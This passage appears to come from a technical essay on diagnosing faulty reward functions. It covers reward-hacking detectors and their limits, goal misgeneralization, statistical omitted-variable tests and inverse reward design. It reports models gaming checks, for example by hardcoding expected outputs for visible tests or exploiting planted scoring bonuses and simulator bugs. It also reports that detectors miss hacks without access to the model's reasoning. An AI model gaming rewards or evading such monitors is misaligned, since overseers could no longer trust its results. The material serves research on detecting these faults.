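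The method's main weakness is that it measures difference from the trusted policy rather than harm, and better statistics would not fix this. With a strong human player as the trusted policy, it would have flagged Move 37. It would also miss any fault that the trusted policy shares.

### Measuring the goal separately

A measure of the real goal that plays no part in training is more useful, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that something like it is necessary. The paper covers training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it proceeds the same way whether or not any accepted answers are wrong. No one can therefore tell the two cases apart from the training record, even a complete one that includes the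 model's parameters and gradients. An alarm that uses only this record and goes off in 90% of runs where the checker accepts wrong answers would also go off in 90% of runs where it accepts none.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify which ones. Moya and colleagues show that, for any monitor and any accepted answer, there is a scenario consistent with the record in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time. An audit helps by checking whether a particular answer is correct, which adds information from outside the record.

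In programming tasks, engineers can get this information easily by holding back some of the tests. A program that just lists the expected outputs for the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, hacks on clearly specified problems rarely passed all the hidden tests. Some models cheated and still failed the visible tests, so an investigator who looks only at high-scoring runs will miss some hacks.

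A separate measure reveals only the omissions it covers. For example, hidden tests that check whether a program works will not show that its code is unreadable.

### Automated detectors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector that has no access to a separate measure, then used such a measure to evaluate it. They trained a small language model to follow instructions and answer health questions, with a larger model scoring the answers. They added a bonus of 0.5 to this clean score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Because they had planted the fault, they knew what the model might exploit and what its answers would have scored without the bonus. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its onset to the step at which the scores with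 and without the bonus had diverged and the irrelevant feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

The detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that reads the training log with the clean score removed. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses at a shortcut and counts how often it appears. It then narrows down the training step at which the shortcut began to spread rapidly and checks some high-scoring answers. If these checks rule out every guess, it raises no alarm.

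The best version of RHDA found all six hacks, and its estimates of when they began were off by a total of 120 training steps. A single run accounted for 82 of those steps. The trick spread so gradually in that run that its onset fell anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. General-purpose coding agents also found every hack, but their errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. One boastful answer can look like a matter of style, and the problem becomes clear only when boasting spreads.

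The proof by Moya and colleagues assumes that a monitor has no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. RHDA's success does not contradict it, because RHDA had the grading rubric and a language model's general knowledge, which were enough to recognize that self-praise does not improve medical advice. RHDA would have much more trouble with a value that neither covered. The main comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it does not show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. RHDA also does not propose repairs.

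Most other detectors judge finished pieces of work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 examples. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. But among the models tested on every dataset, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks involving software tools than on the other datasets. The cause is unclear because those two datasets differ from the others in several ways. More fundamentally, the models could consider the designers' intentions only where the transcript contained them.

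In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was better at detecting reward hacks when it compared several records of coding work than when it saw them one at a time, scoring 63% against 45%.

An agent's actions carry some evidence of reward hacking, but the detectors tested in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) got much of their accuracy from the agent's written reasoning. A small detector trained on records that included this reasoning caught 83% of hacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. Large language models caught 44% when the reasoning was blanked out of the records.

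### Six causes of the same behavior

After confirming that the behavior is unwanted and that somebody can describe a better alternative, the investigator can use the table to look for the cause. It lists the possible causes, what to expect if each one is responsible, and how to check it.

| Cause | Prediction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted value | The unwanted behavior scores at least as well as the alternative, whatever the weights | Score both, then try other weights |
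| Poor optimization | The alternative scores higher, even in the training environment | Score both in training |
| Bug in the environment or reward code | The run contains events or scores that the designers' rules do not allow | Replay the run and recalculate its reward |
| Wrong weight | Different weights on the existing terms make the alternative score higher | Look for such weights |
| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | The alternative scores higher in the new setting, but the system did well in training | Score both in both settings |
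| Designer's false belief | The designer is wrong about what one of the behaviors leads to | Ask for predictions and compare them with events |

More than one cause can be present, so finding one does not rule out the rest.

### Poor optimization and the pit

The grid from Jueng's teaching tool, in which an agent heads for a pit when a goal lies farther off, is small enough to work out by hand. The goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. Every step before the last costs 0.1, and each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.95. The goal is worth 10, so the route to it is worth

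0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38.

If the pit gives a reward of r, the route to the pit is worth

0.95³ × r − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857r − 0.285.

The route to the pit and the route to the goal are worth the same when the pit reward, r, is 7.774. The pit route is worth 4.00 when r is 5, which is less than the goal route, and 16.86 when r is 20, which is more. Jueng's agent went to a pit at both settings.

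At 5, the agent had explored too little, and more exploration would fix that. At 20, more exploration would only confirm that the pit gives the most reward, so the designers would have to change the reward.

Jueng told the two cases apart by computing the optimal policy with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbors until the values stop changing. The agent's behavior matched that policy only at 20.

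The reward of 5 for falling into a pit didn't cause the behavior on this grid, but it is still a mistake if the designers want the agent to stay out of pits. If the goal were 15 steps away, the route to it would be worth 3.85, and the pit, with its reward of 5, would be the better choice. An engineer who only improved the exploration would leave that mistake in place.

### When nobody can compute the best policy

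Value iteration is impossible for most systems of practical interest, though it is easy with 25 cells. The calculation above compared only two routes, and the same method works for many more systems. Ng (2018) calls it the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. The engineer takes what the system did and a behavior that people judge to be better, and scores both under the written reward. If the better behavior scores higher, the optimizer failed to find it. If it scores the same or lower, the fault is in the reward.

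Ng's example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off, but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The engineer scores the pilot's landing with the helicopter's reward function. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the system's. The delivery robot's shortcut scores higher than the detour, which indicates a fault in the reward function. For a language model, an engineer can write the answer that users wanted and run it through the scoring model.

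The test depends on correctly judging which behavior is better. Someone who applied it to Move 37 and assumed a conventional move was better would have looked for a fault that did not exist. The system must also be capable of the better behavior, and it might not be if the pilot can see things that the helicopter's sensors miss. If the better behavior does score higher, that shows only that the reward ranks these two behaviors correctly, and a third behavior, worse than both, might score higher still.

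Ng therefore recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting the results. If 95% of the errors trace back to the scoring function, even a perfect optimizer would remove only about 5% of them.

When nobody can supply a better example, engineers can strengthen the optimization by training longer or using a larger model. The unwanted behavior should become rarer if poor optimization is the cause, and more common if the reward is the cause. It became more common when Pan and colleagues trained larger models on the traffic proxy. This is weaker evidence, because behavior can change abruptly at a model size the engineers never try.

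### Bugs in the environment or the reward code

Ng's test would misdiagnose a failure in the study by Pan and colleagues. In Riverraid the player flies a plane along a river, and the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. This usually worked well because agents that survived longer also collected more points. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. A stopped plane scores well on survival, so Ng's test would have indicated a fault in the reward, although the obvious repair was to fix the simulator.

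An engineer should look for bugs before comparing scores. They can replay the run to check whether everything in it could happen under the rules as the designers understood them. They can also recalculate the reward by hand and compare it with the code's output. Dharna and colleagues point out that flawed rewards and loopholes in the environment need different repairs, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

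When a system learns in simulation and then works in the real world, a simpler check is to test it in the simulator first. Ng's lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* use a helicopter as an example. If it flies well in the simulator but badly outdoors, the simulator is wrong. Ng compares the helicopter's score with the pilot's only if it also flies badly in simulation. The cost function is the squared distance between the helicopter and where it should be. A jerky flight that stays close to the right position receives almost no penalty, so a passenger's comfort would be an omitted value.

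### A wrong weight on a value that was included

Once engineers have confirmed that the reward is at fault, they still need to know whether it lacks a term or has the wrong weight on one. They can check whether any reasonable weights on the existing terms would give the preferred behavior the highest reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward has a penalty p for each paved cell and a separate penalty for each gravel cell. The shortcut crosses two paved cells and the detour crosses four, and neither crosses gravel. The detour would have the lower total penalty only if 4p were less than 2p, which is impossible for any positive p. The weights therefore cannot be the explanation, so the reward must be missing something that distinguishes the routes.

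The result is less clear if the detour crosses one paved cell and one gravel cell. Under the written penalties of 1 and 3, the detour's total penalty is 4, so the robot still takes the shortcut. But it would take the detour if p + g were less than 2p, that is, if g were less than p. The owner's complaint might mean only that the engineers had set the gravel penalty too high.

A second comparison can settle this. Suppose that at a site without flower beds, the owner prefers a route with two paved cells to a route with one paved cell and one gravel cell. Then 2p must be less than p + g, so g must be greater than p. No weights satisfy both preferences, so paving and gravel cannot explain the owner's choices. In general, each preference gives one inequality, and engineers can use a linear program to check whether any weights satisfy them all.

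A contradiction can have causes other than a missing value. The owner may have made a mistake, or may mind the first gravel cell more than the tenth, which a weighted sum cannot express. The reward may also measure something badly, for example by using average speed to represent commuting time. Finding no contradiction is also inconclusive, because the engineers may not have asked about enough routes.

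### A wrong goal learned from a correct reward

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Langosco and colleagues, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), define goal misgeneralization as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new environment but pursuing the wrong goal.

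From the outside, this looks much like the delivery robot at its new site, because in both cases a system that behaved well in training does something unwanted in a place its designers hadn't tried. An engineer can tell the two apart by checking how the written reward scores the behavior. The robot's shortcut scores better than the detour at the new site, whereas walking past the coin scores worse than collecting it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite the negative reward. Adding a term to that reward would not address the fault, because the reward already penalized the behavior.

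Poor optimization also leaves the preferred behavior with the higher score, so the engineer has to check how well the agent did in training. With the pit reward at 5, Jueng's agent did badly in training, whereas the coin agent had done well. The two cases can become harder to tell apart over time. *Institutional AI* also describes agents that learned to chop down trees as fast as possible while they were still too clumsy for this to do any harm. As they became more skilled, they cleared the whole grid and went a long time without reward before learning to leave some trees standing.

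Engineers can test for goal misgeneralization by varying the training environment while keeping the reward the same. If the agent learns to follow the coin when its position varies, the reward was adequate. The reward may still be adequate if the agent fails, because *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grids could still learn the wrong goal. Methods that concentrate on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more reliable.

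### A designer's false belief

All of these comparisons rely on someone's judgment that one behavior is better than another. That judgment may rest on a factual mistake, as when the supervisor confused the safe switch with the dangerous one. Scoring the two behaviors would then make a good reward look faulty.

To check for this, an investigator can ask the person what they expect each behavior to lead to, and compare the answers with what actually happens. Researchers have also modeled such beliefs formally, as part of inferring the intended reward from the written one. Suppose the owner of the flower bed objects to the shortcut because the robot's wheels will crush the tulip bulbs, but the gardener has already dug up the bulbs for the winter. If the owner then stops objecting, a permanent penalty for crossing the bed would be the wrong repair. The reward function would still leave out the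 bulbs, which the owner cares about, so the engineers would need to fix that before the gardener replants them. If the owner still objects, the bulbs were not the whole reason, and the engineers should ask what else the robot disturbed.

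## Statistical tests for omitted variables and what carries over

Engineers who have traced a fault to a term missing from the reward function still have to identify it. Statisticians face a similar problem when a model omits a variable that matters. Some of their tests don't require a list of candidate variables, which would suit an engineer who has no candidates, but these tests detect less than their names suggest.

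### How an omission distorts a slope

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot's site scores many routes by how much each one bothers them. Let y be the score, x the length of the route and z the amount of flower bed it crosses, each measured from its average. The scores follow

y = 2x + 3z + noise,

and at this site longer routes tend to cross more flowers:

z = 0.5x + noise.

The engineers record x and y but never think of flowers, so they fit a straight line to y using x alone. One extra unit of route length adds 2 to y directly. On average, a route that is one unit longer also crosses 0.5 more units of flower bed, which adds another 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The fitted slope is therefore 3.5 instead of 2, and the engineers overestimate how much the owner minds distance.

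The error of 1.5 is omitted-variable bias. In general, this bias equals the omitted variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. It is zero if either of these is zero, as the textbook chapter *Endogeneity* explains. If the flower beds were scattered without regard to route length, the fitted slope would be 2. That would be enough for a statistician who wanted the effect of distance, but the engineers' reward would still have no term for flowers, so they need to find z whether or not its absence distorts anything else.

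If longer routes keep crossing more flowers, the slope of 3.5 is still useful, because 3.5x is the best prediction of the owner's score from length alone.

The residual is the part of each score that the fitted line does not predict. Fitting by least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with x, so a plot of residuals against route length will not show a trend, but the residuals still contain the part of z that is unrelated to x. This makes a candidate variable easy to check once someone has named it. If somebody later measures the flower beds, the residuals will rise with z, and a regression on both variables will recover the slopes of 2 and 3.

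### RESET and what it detects

Ramsey's regression specification error test (RESET) doesn't require a candidate for the omitted variable. The statistics program Stata runs it with the command "ovtest", where "ov" stands for "omitted variables". The test has four steps.

1. Fit y using x, and calculate the fitted value ŷ for each case.
2. Square and cube the fitted values.
3. Fit y again, this time using x, ŷ² and ŷ³.
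4. Test whether the coefficients on ŷ² and ŷ³ could both be zero. If that is implausible, reject the original model.

Because ŷ is a straight-line function of x, its square and cube are curves in x. They improve the prediction only if the true relationship between x and the average of y is curved.

The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge has long argued that RESET tests only the shape of the relationship. He explained why in *Interpretation RESET-Test* (Wooldridge, 2011), a message to a Stata mailing list. Suppose y depends linearly on x and z, and the average of z given x is linear in x. Then the average of y given x is also linear in x, so no curve predicts y better than a line. For the robot's routes, the average of y given x is 2x + 3(0.5x) = 3.5x. A model that omits z gets a slope of 3.5 instead of 2, but because the relationship is still linear, RESET rejects the model only as often as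 it would reject a correct one.

Bland checked this by simulation in *RESET*. Bland generated wages that depended on education and ability, with a true effect of 1 for each, and left ability out of the regression. In one sample of 1,000 people, the estimated effect of education was 1.49, but RESET did not detect a problem. Over 1,000 such samples, the test rejected the model 4.3% of the time. When Bland instead left out the square of an included variable, the test rejected the model overwhelmingly.

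RESET can detect the missing flowers if the site has a different layout. Suppose the shortest and longest routes both cross a lot of flower bed, so that, apart from a constant, z = 0.5x² + noise. The average of y is now 2x + 1.5x². If route lengths are spread symmetrically around their average, the fitted line is ŷ = 2x, and ŷ² is 4x². The second regression gives ŷ² a coefficient of 1.5/4 = 0.375, and with enough routes the test rejects the model. It does so even though the fitted slope on length, 2, is correct, and it gave no warning when the slope was off by 1.5.

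A rejection doesn't establish that a variable is missing, either. The same curve would appear if the owner had no interest in flowers but particularly disliked extremely long routes. Wooldridge also explained how adding a relevant variable can turn a pass into a failure, which had puzzled the Stata user. Suppose y depends on z and on z², and z is unrelated to x. A regression on x alone passes, because the average of y is a straight line in x. Adding z improves the model but exposes the curve in z, so the test rejects the better model after passing the worse one.

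### Comparing estimates that should agree

The economist Jerry Hausman proposed another approach in 1978, which is to estimate the same quantity in two ways. One estimate is precise but correct only if the model omits nothing important, while the other is noisier but correct even if the model omits something. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the model.

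For example, suppose roadworks lengthen some of the robot's routes on random days without taking it over any more flowers. The engineers can estimate the effect of length using only the variation that the roadworks cause. Flowers do not rise with length in that variation, so the estimate is about 2, compared with 3.5 from the ordinary regression. If the standard errors are 0.3 and 0.1, the Hausman statistic is

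(3.5 − 2)² ÷ (0.3² − 0.1²) = 2.25 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 28.

If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the engineers can be confident that the ordinary regression is missing something. The test does not identify what is missing, and its result depends on the roadworks being as harmless as the engineers assumed. If the diversions ran through flower beds at the usual rate, both estimates would be 3.5 and the test would not detect the omission.

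Engineers can also compare the same estimate across settings. Suppose the same owner has a second site, where the flower beds surround the depot and longer routes go around them. There,

z = −0.5x + noise,

and the slope of y on x is 2 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5. Nothing about the owner has changed, but the slope has fallen from 3.5 to 0.5. Each regression would pass RESET on its own, and only the break between them exposes the omission. The inference relies on the owner's preferences being the same at both sites. A second owner who cared less about distance could produce the same break with nothing omitted.

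Once somebody suggests that flowers are the omitted variable, the engineers can also use the break to estimate how much flowers matter. Suppose their maps show that the amount of flower bed rises by 0.5 per unit of length at the first site and falls by 0.5 at the second. If a is the effect of length and b the effect of flowers, the slopes at the two sites give a + 0.5b = 3.5 and a − 0.5b = 0.5, so a = 2 and b = 3. But two sites can't confirm that flowers are the cause. If the number of windows passed rises by 0.3 per unit of length at the first site and falls by 0.3 at the second, windows fit equally well, with an effect of 5. A third site could separate the two explanations. If flowers rise by 0.2 per unit of length there and windows by 0.4, the flower explanation predicts a slope of 2.6 and the window explanation a slope of 4.

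Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, use such a comparison to expose an omission in real data. They revisited a study of 584 US counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007, and compared the change in teenage employment there with the change in 1,377 counties that kept the federal minimum. The comparison suggests that the increase reduced teenage employment by 2.77%. But the same comparison for 2006, before the increase, gives a fall of 3.9%. Adjusting for the counties' recorded characteristics barely changed the 2006 figure, so something unrecorded was probably causing employment in the two groups to diverge. A gap of zero in 2006 would not have ruled out an omission, because groups can move in parallel before a policy and diverge afterward for reasons other than the policy.

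The two groups of counties differed a great deal in population, education, poverty and region, but these recorded characteristics had little effect. Wang and colleagues found that they explained only about 1.4% of the variation in employment trends among the comparison counties. As in the route example, a large imbalance produces little bias when the variable hardly affects the outcome.

### How strong would an omitted variable have to be?

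Researchers often have no second estimate or second setting. They can then ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn their result, which is called sensitivity analysis. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) proposed the robustness value, which is the minimum share of the remaining variation in both x and y that an omitted variable would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. The remaining variation is what is left after the regression accounts for the other recorded variables and, for y, also x.

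The calculation needs only two numbers from a standard regression table: the t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. With f = |t| ÷ √df, the robustness value is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

If t is 4 and there are 400 degrees of freedom, f is 4/20 = 0.2 and

RV = ½ × (√(0.0016 + 0.16) − 0.04) = ½ × (0.402 − 0.04) ≈ 0.18.

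An omitted variable could therefore account for the whole effect if it explains 18% of the remaining variation in both x and y, but not if it explains less than 18% of each. If it explains more than 18% of one and less of the other, the researcher has to calculate the bias for that pair of values. A variable that explains all the remaining variation in y would need to explain only f² ÷ (1 + f²), or 3.8%, of the remaining variation in x to account for the whole effect.

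Collecting more data does not make a result more robust in this sense. A study with a t-value of 40 and 40,000 degrees of freedom also has an f of 0.2, so its robustness value is the same 18%, although its result looks ten times as secure by t-value alone.

A high robustness value can also accompany a bad estimate. If x and both noise terms in the route example have a variance of 1, the regression with the slope of 3.5 has a robustness value of 65%, even though omitting flowers inflates the slope by 1.5. The robustness value measures how strong an omitted variable would have to be to bring the slope to zero, and the engineers' slope was never near zero. A high value is therefore only modestly reassuring for a reward, where the size of each weight affects what the system does.

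### Benchmarking against recorded variables

A figure of 18% is hard to interpret without some idea of how strong omitted variables tend to be, so researchers use benchmarking, which compares the hypothetical variable with a recorded one.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, illustrate it with a survey of 1,276 refugees who had been in their villages in Darfur, Sudan, during attacks. Those injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace. The robustness value is 13.9%. Gender was a natural benchmark because the attackers had singled out women. A variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 0.9% of the variation in injury, too little to remove the effect. Even a variable three times as strong would leave an estimate of 0.03.

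The result depends heavily on the benchmark, however. An omitted variable only a fifth as strong as a person's home village would turn the estimate negative, to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues think such a variable is unlikely, because village was the most important influence that the regression accounted for. It explained most of the differences in attitudes, and the attackers had treated some villages more violently than others. This argument depends on knowledge of the attacks, which Cinelli and colleagues say no statistical result can replace.

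Simple benchmarking can mislead even a researcher who correctly guesses how strong the omitted variable is relative to a recorded one. In a simulation in the same tutorial, x has no effect on y, and one recorded variable and one omitted variable are equally strong. The regression without the omitted variable estimates x's effect as 0.5. A researcher who assumes the omitted variable is as strong as the recorded one appears gets a corrected estimate of 0.31 instead of zero, because the omission also distorts the recorded variable's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett's formal method accounts for this distortion and returns zero.

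The formal method assumes that the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the recorded ones. In *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, Basu (2023) considers this assumption hard to defend in most observational studies and shows that the method fails without it. In one version, the calculation that should give an upper bound on the omitted variable's strength gives a lower bound instead, so it can't rule out a strong omitted variable.

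More recent papers urge caution about benchmarks of any kind. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that a benchmark places no limit on the real omitted variable unless researchers assume that variable is effectively interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also warns that benchmarks cannot rule out an omission, though it finds them useful to researchers who know their subject well. Interchangeability is a particularly poor assumption for rewards. Designers often leave a value out because it is hard to measure or nobody thought of it, so it is unlikely to resemble the values they included.

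### Oster's delta

The most popular benchmark in economics comes from Oster's *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*. Economists had long added control variables to a regression and been reassured if the main coefficient hardly moved. Oster pointed out that this is informative only if the recorded variables are a guide to the unrecorded ones, and that the movement should be judged against how much the controls improve the prediction.

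Suppose adding controls moves a coefficient from 5 to 4 and raises the share of variation explained from 20% to 50%. If a complete set of variables would explain 80%, the unrecorded variables would add another 30 percentage points, as much as the controls did. In the simplest version of the method, they would then move the coefficient by another 1, to 3. This assumes that the unrecorded variables are as closely related to x as the recorded ones, relative to how well each group predicts y. Delta is the ratio of the unrecorded variables' relationship to that of the recorded ones, so here it equals 1. Researchers usually report the delta that would make the effect zero and treat a result as robust if it is above 1.

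Masten and Poirier (2023), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a serious flaw in this practice. A researcher who has found a positive effect usually wants to know whether the true effect could be negative, and the delta needed for a negative effect can be much smaller than the delta needed for an effect of exactly zero. They reanalyzed a study that linked club and association membership in German cities to Nazi party recruitment. Delta had to reach −32 before an effect of zero fitted the data, which makes the result look extremely robust, but a negative effect fitted at a delta of only 0.586.

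This can happen because the effect for a given delta is a solution of a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions. As delta changes, a negative solution can appear without the effect ever passing through zero. Masten and Poirier proved that the delta needed to reverse a sign is never above 1, so no result is robust to a change of sign by the customary standard.

In the supplement to the final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026, Masten and Poirier (2026) survey 31 papers in leading economics journals that used Oster's work. Fourteen reported the delta for an effect of exactly zero, and one of those wrongly described it as the amount needed to reverse the sign. They also show how unstable the corrected estimates can be. For one published estimate of 0.495, a delta of exactly 1 allows a corrected value of either 0.412 or 197, and a delta of 0.9999 also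 allows 3,200.

Researchers can exclude such values by limiting how large the bias may be, and some published findings then hold up. In one study, the effect reached zero at a delta of 9.1, but its sign could reverse at 0.998. If the bias is at most three times the estimate, the sign cannot reverse until delta reaches 3.4. The critique is therefore less damaging than the theorem suggests, but the limit is another judgment the researcher has to defend.

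Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, offer a replacement that compares how strongly recorded and omitted variables predict x, and allows the two groups to be correlated. They applied it to research on whether life on the American frontier made people more individualistic. The original study had used Oster's method to argue that omitted variables did not affect its conclusions. By the new measure, results based on questionnaires were often sensitive to omitted variables, while those based on elections and property taxes remained robust. Choosing between such measures means choosing an assumption about unrecorded variables, and the data cannot show which assumption is correct.

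### Applying the tools to a reward

These tools apply to reward functions mostly by analogy, since statisticians did not design them for that purpose. People's judgments of the system's behavior, which serve as evidence of the intended reward, take the place of y. The features in the proxy reward take the place of x, and the omitted value takes the place of z.

A residual is then the difference between a person's judgment and the proxy's score, once both are on the same scale. The delivery robot's written reward gave the shortcut a penalty of 2, while the owner would have given it 2 + f + n, where f is the penalty for the flowers and n is the penalty for passing the window. The residual is f + n for the shortcut and zero for the detour, which suggests looking at what the shortcut has and the detour lacks. If people only compare routes, without scoring them, there is no numerical residual.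 The nearest equivalent is a pair of routes that a person and the proxy rank in opposite orders.

| Tool | Version for a reward | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESET | Predict people's scores from the proxy's features, then add powers of the prediction | The powers improve the prediction | A listed feature has a curved effect |
| Hausman test | Estimate a weight from everyday cases and again from cases where engineers varied the feature at random | The two weights differ | The random variation changed something else |
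| Comparison across settings | Estimate the weights separately at each site or stage of training | A weight changes | The people judging have different preferences |
| Robustness value | Calculate how strong an unlisted value would have to be to cancel an inferred weight | A weak one would be enough | None, since this measures vulnerability and detects nothing |
| Benchmarking and delta | Compare that strength with the listed features | A value as strong as a listed one would be enough | The omitted value may be unlike the listed ones |

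*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats learning from people's preferences as a causal problem, and lists unobserved confounding, the distortion that an unrecorded common cause produces, among its difficulties. It recommends deliberately controlling hidden factors when collecting comparisons, rather than passively gathering whatever users produce. At the robot's first site, that would mean asking the owner about long routes without flowers and short routes with many. Length and flowers would then no longer be correlated, and the slope on length would be 2.

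*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that large samples have the same limit here as they do for the robustness value. In its experiment, simulated people judge by the true features while the learner sees slightly wrong versions of them. More comparisons reduce the random error in the learned weights but not the error from the wrong features.

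Sometimes, however, the variable missing from training data is a fact about the circumstances rather than a value. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers systems that learn from records of past decisions, where the decision-makers may have known something the records omit. Suppose human drivers had cut across the flower beds only in winter, when the beds were empty, and the owner never minded. If the records omit the season, crossing flower beds will look harmless. The engineers could add a term for flowers and learn a weight of zero for it. They need to record the season, because the reward already has the right term.

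### Where the analogy fails

Testing a regression for omitted variables requires data on the outcome, which here is people's judgment of the system's actions. An engineer usually has the proxy's score for every action the system took but human judgments of very few. Using the proxy's score as the outcome does not help, because a written reward is an exact function of its own features. Every residual is zero, and the tests find nothing missing, whatever the designers left out. A learned reward comes with the human comparisons it was trained on, but those cover only the answers that people happened to compare.

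Optimization causes a separate problem, because regression describes typical cases while an optimizer looks for the case that scores best. Suppose the engineers build a reward from their first regression, with a penalty of 3.5 per unit of length. Among ordinary routes, it predicts the owner's scores fairly well, with a typical error of about 3.2 if x and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The robot then searches every possible path and finds one that is 2 shorter than average but crosses 4 more of flower bed. The reward predicts that this route will bother the owner 7 less than an average one, but it actually bothers them 2 × (−2) + 3 × 4 = 8 more. The error is 15, nearly five times the typical size.

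This was not apparent in the sample because shorter routes there crossed fewer flowers. Length was a good proxy for flowers in the sample, but the correlation failed once the robot searched for routes. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, systems likewise exploited proxies that correlated strongly with the true reward.

Engineers can also look for the broken connection. Shorter routes bother the owner less among ordinary routes at the first site, but among the routes the robot prefers after training, the shorter ones may bother the owner more because they cut through the flower beds. This change resembles the fall in slope between the owner's two sites, except that it occurs between early and late training. Comparison across settings is therefore the most promising of these tools for rewards, but it requires new judgments of what the trained system does. The trainers who plotted their agent's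 accuracy separately from its reward had such judgments in the form of correct answers.

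## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Engineers rarely have many human judgments of their system's behavior, but they have the reward they wrote and usually remember the site they wrote it for. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, needs only those two things.

### Reading a reward in context

The method assumes only that the written reward works well in the setting its designers had in mind. If two candidate rewards make the same behavior optimal in that setting, the written reward is equally good evidence for both, even when it is identical to one of them.

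Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said. Similarly, if the design site had no flowers, their absence from the reward function is weak evidence about whether the designer cares about them, because the designer had no reason to mention them.

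The theory of faulty rewards in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* does not allow for this, because it assumes that the written reward does not depend on the environment once the intended reward is fixed. Under that assumption, a missing term for flowers would be the same evidence about the intended reward whether or not the designers' environment contained flowers.

### The likelihood

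Let w̃ be the written weights, w a candidate for the intended weights, and M the design site. Let φ̃ list the features of the robot's behavior at M when it optimizes w̃, averaged over the routes it might take. The probability that a designer with intentions w would write w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w · φ̃) ÷ Z(w).

The product w · φ̃ is the candidate's score for the behavior the written reward produces. The higher the score, the more likely a designer who intended the candidate would have chosen that written reward. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the candidate's prior probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1 across all candidates, which gives the posterior.

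The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If β is zero, the designer chooses at random, and the written reward is no evidence of the intended one. As β grows, the designer comes closer to always choosing a reward that produces the best possible behavior at the design site.

The normalizing term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ describes the behavior each reward would produce.

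### Four candidates for the delivery robot

Suppose the design site offered the delivery robot two routes, one over four paved cells and one over two gravel cells, with no flower beds or occupied windows near either. The engineers wrote a penalty of 1 for paving and 3 for gravel, so the routes cost 4 and 6 and the robot took the paving. Consider four candidates for the intended reward:

- the reward as written;
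- the same, plus a penalty of 10 per flower-bed cell;
- the same, plus a penalty of 10 for passing an occupied window;
- the written reward with the paving and gravel penalties swapped.

For simplicity, suppose that the engineers could have written any of these four and that the robot always takes the cheaper route. The first three rewards would all send it over the paving, and the fourth would send it over the gravel. With β = 1, the likelihood of the written reward under the first candidate is

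e⁻⁴ ÷ (3e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.319.

The second and third candidates give the same figure, because the site has nothing for their extra penalties to apply to. Under the swapped penalties the paved route costs 12 and the gravel route costs 2, so the likelihood is

e⁻¹² ÷ (3e⁻¹² + e⁻²) = 0.000045.

With equal priors, the first three candidates therefore each get a probability of about one third, and the swapped reward gets about 1 in 21,000. If β were 0.1, the swapped reward would have a probability of 18%, but the first three would remain equally probable at any value of β.

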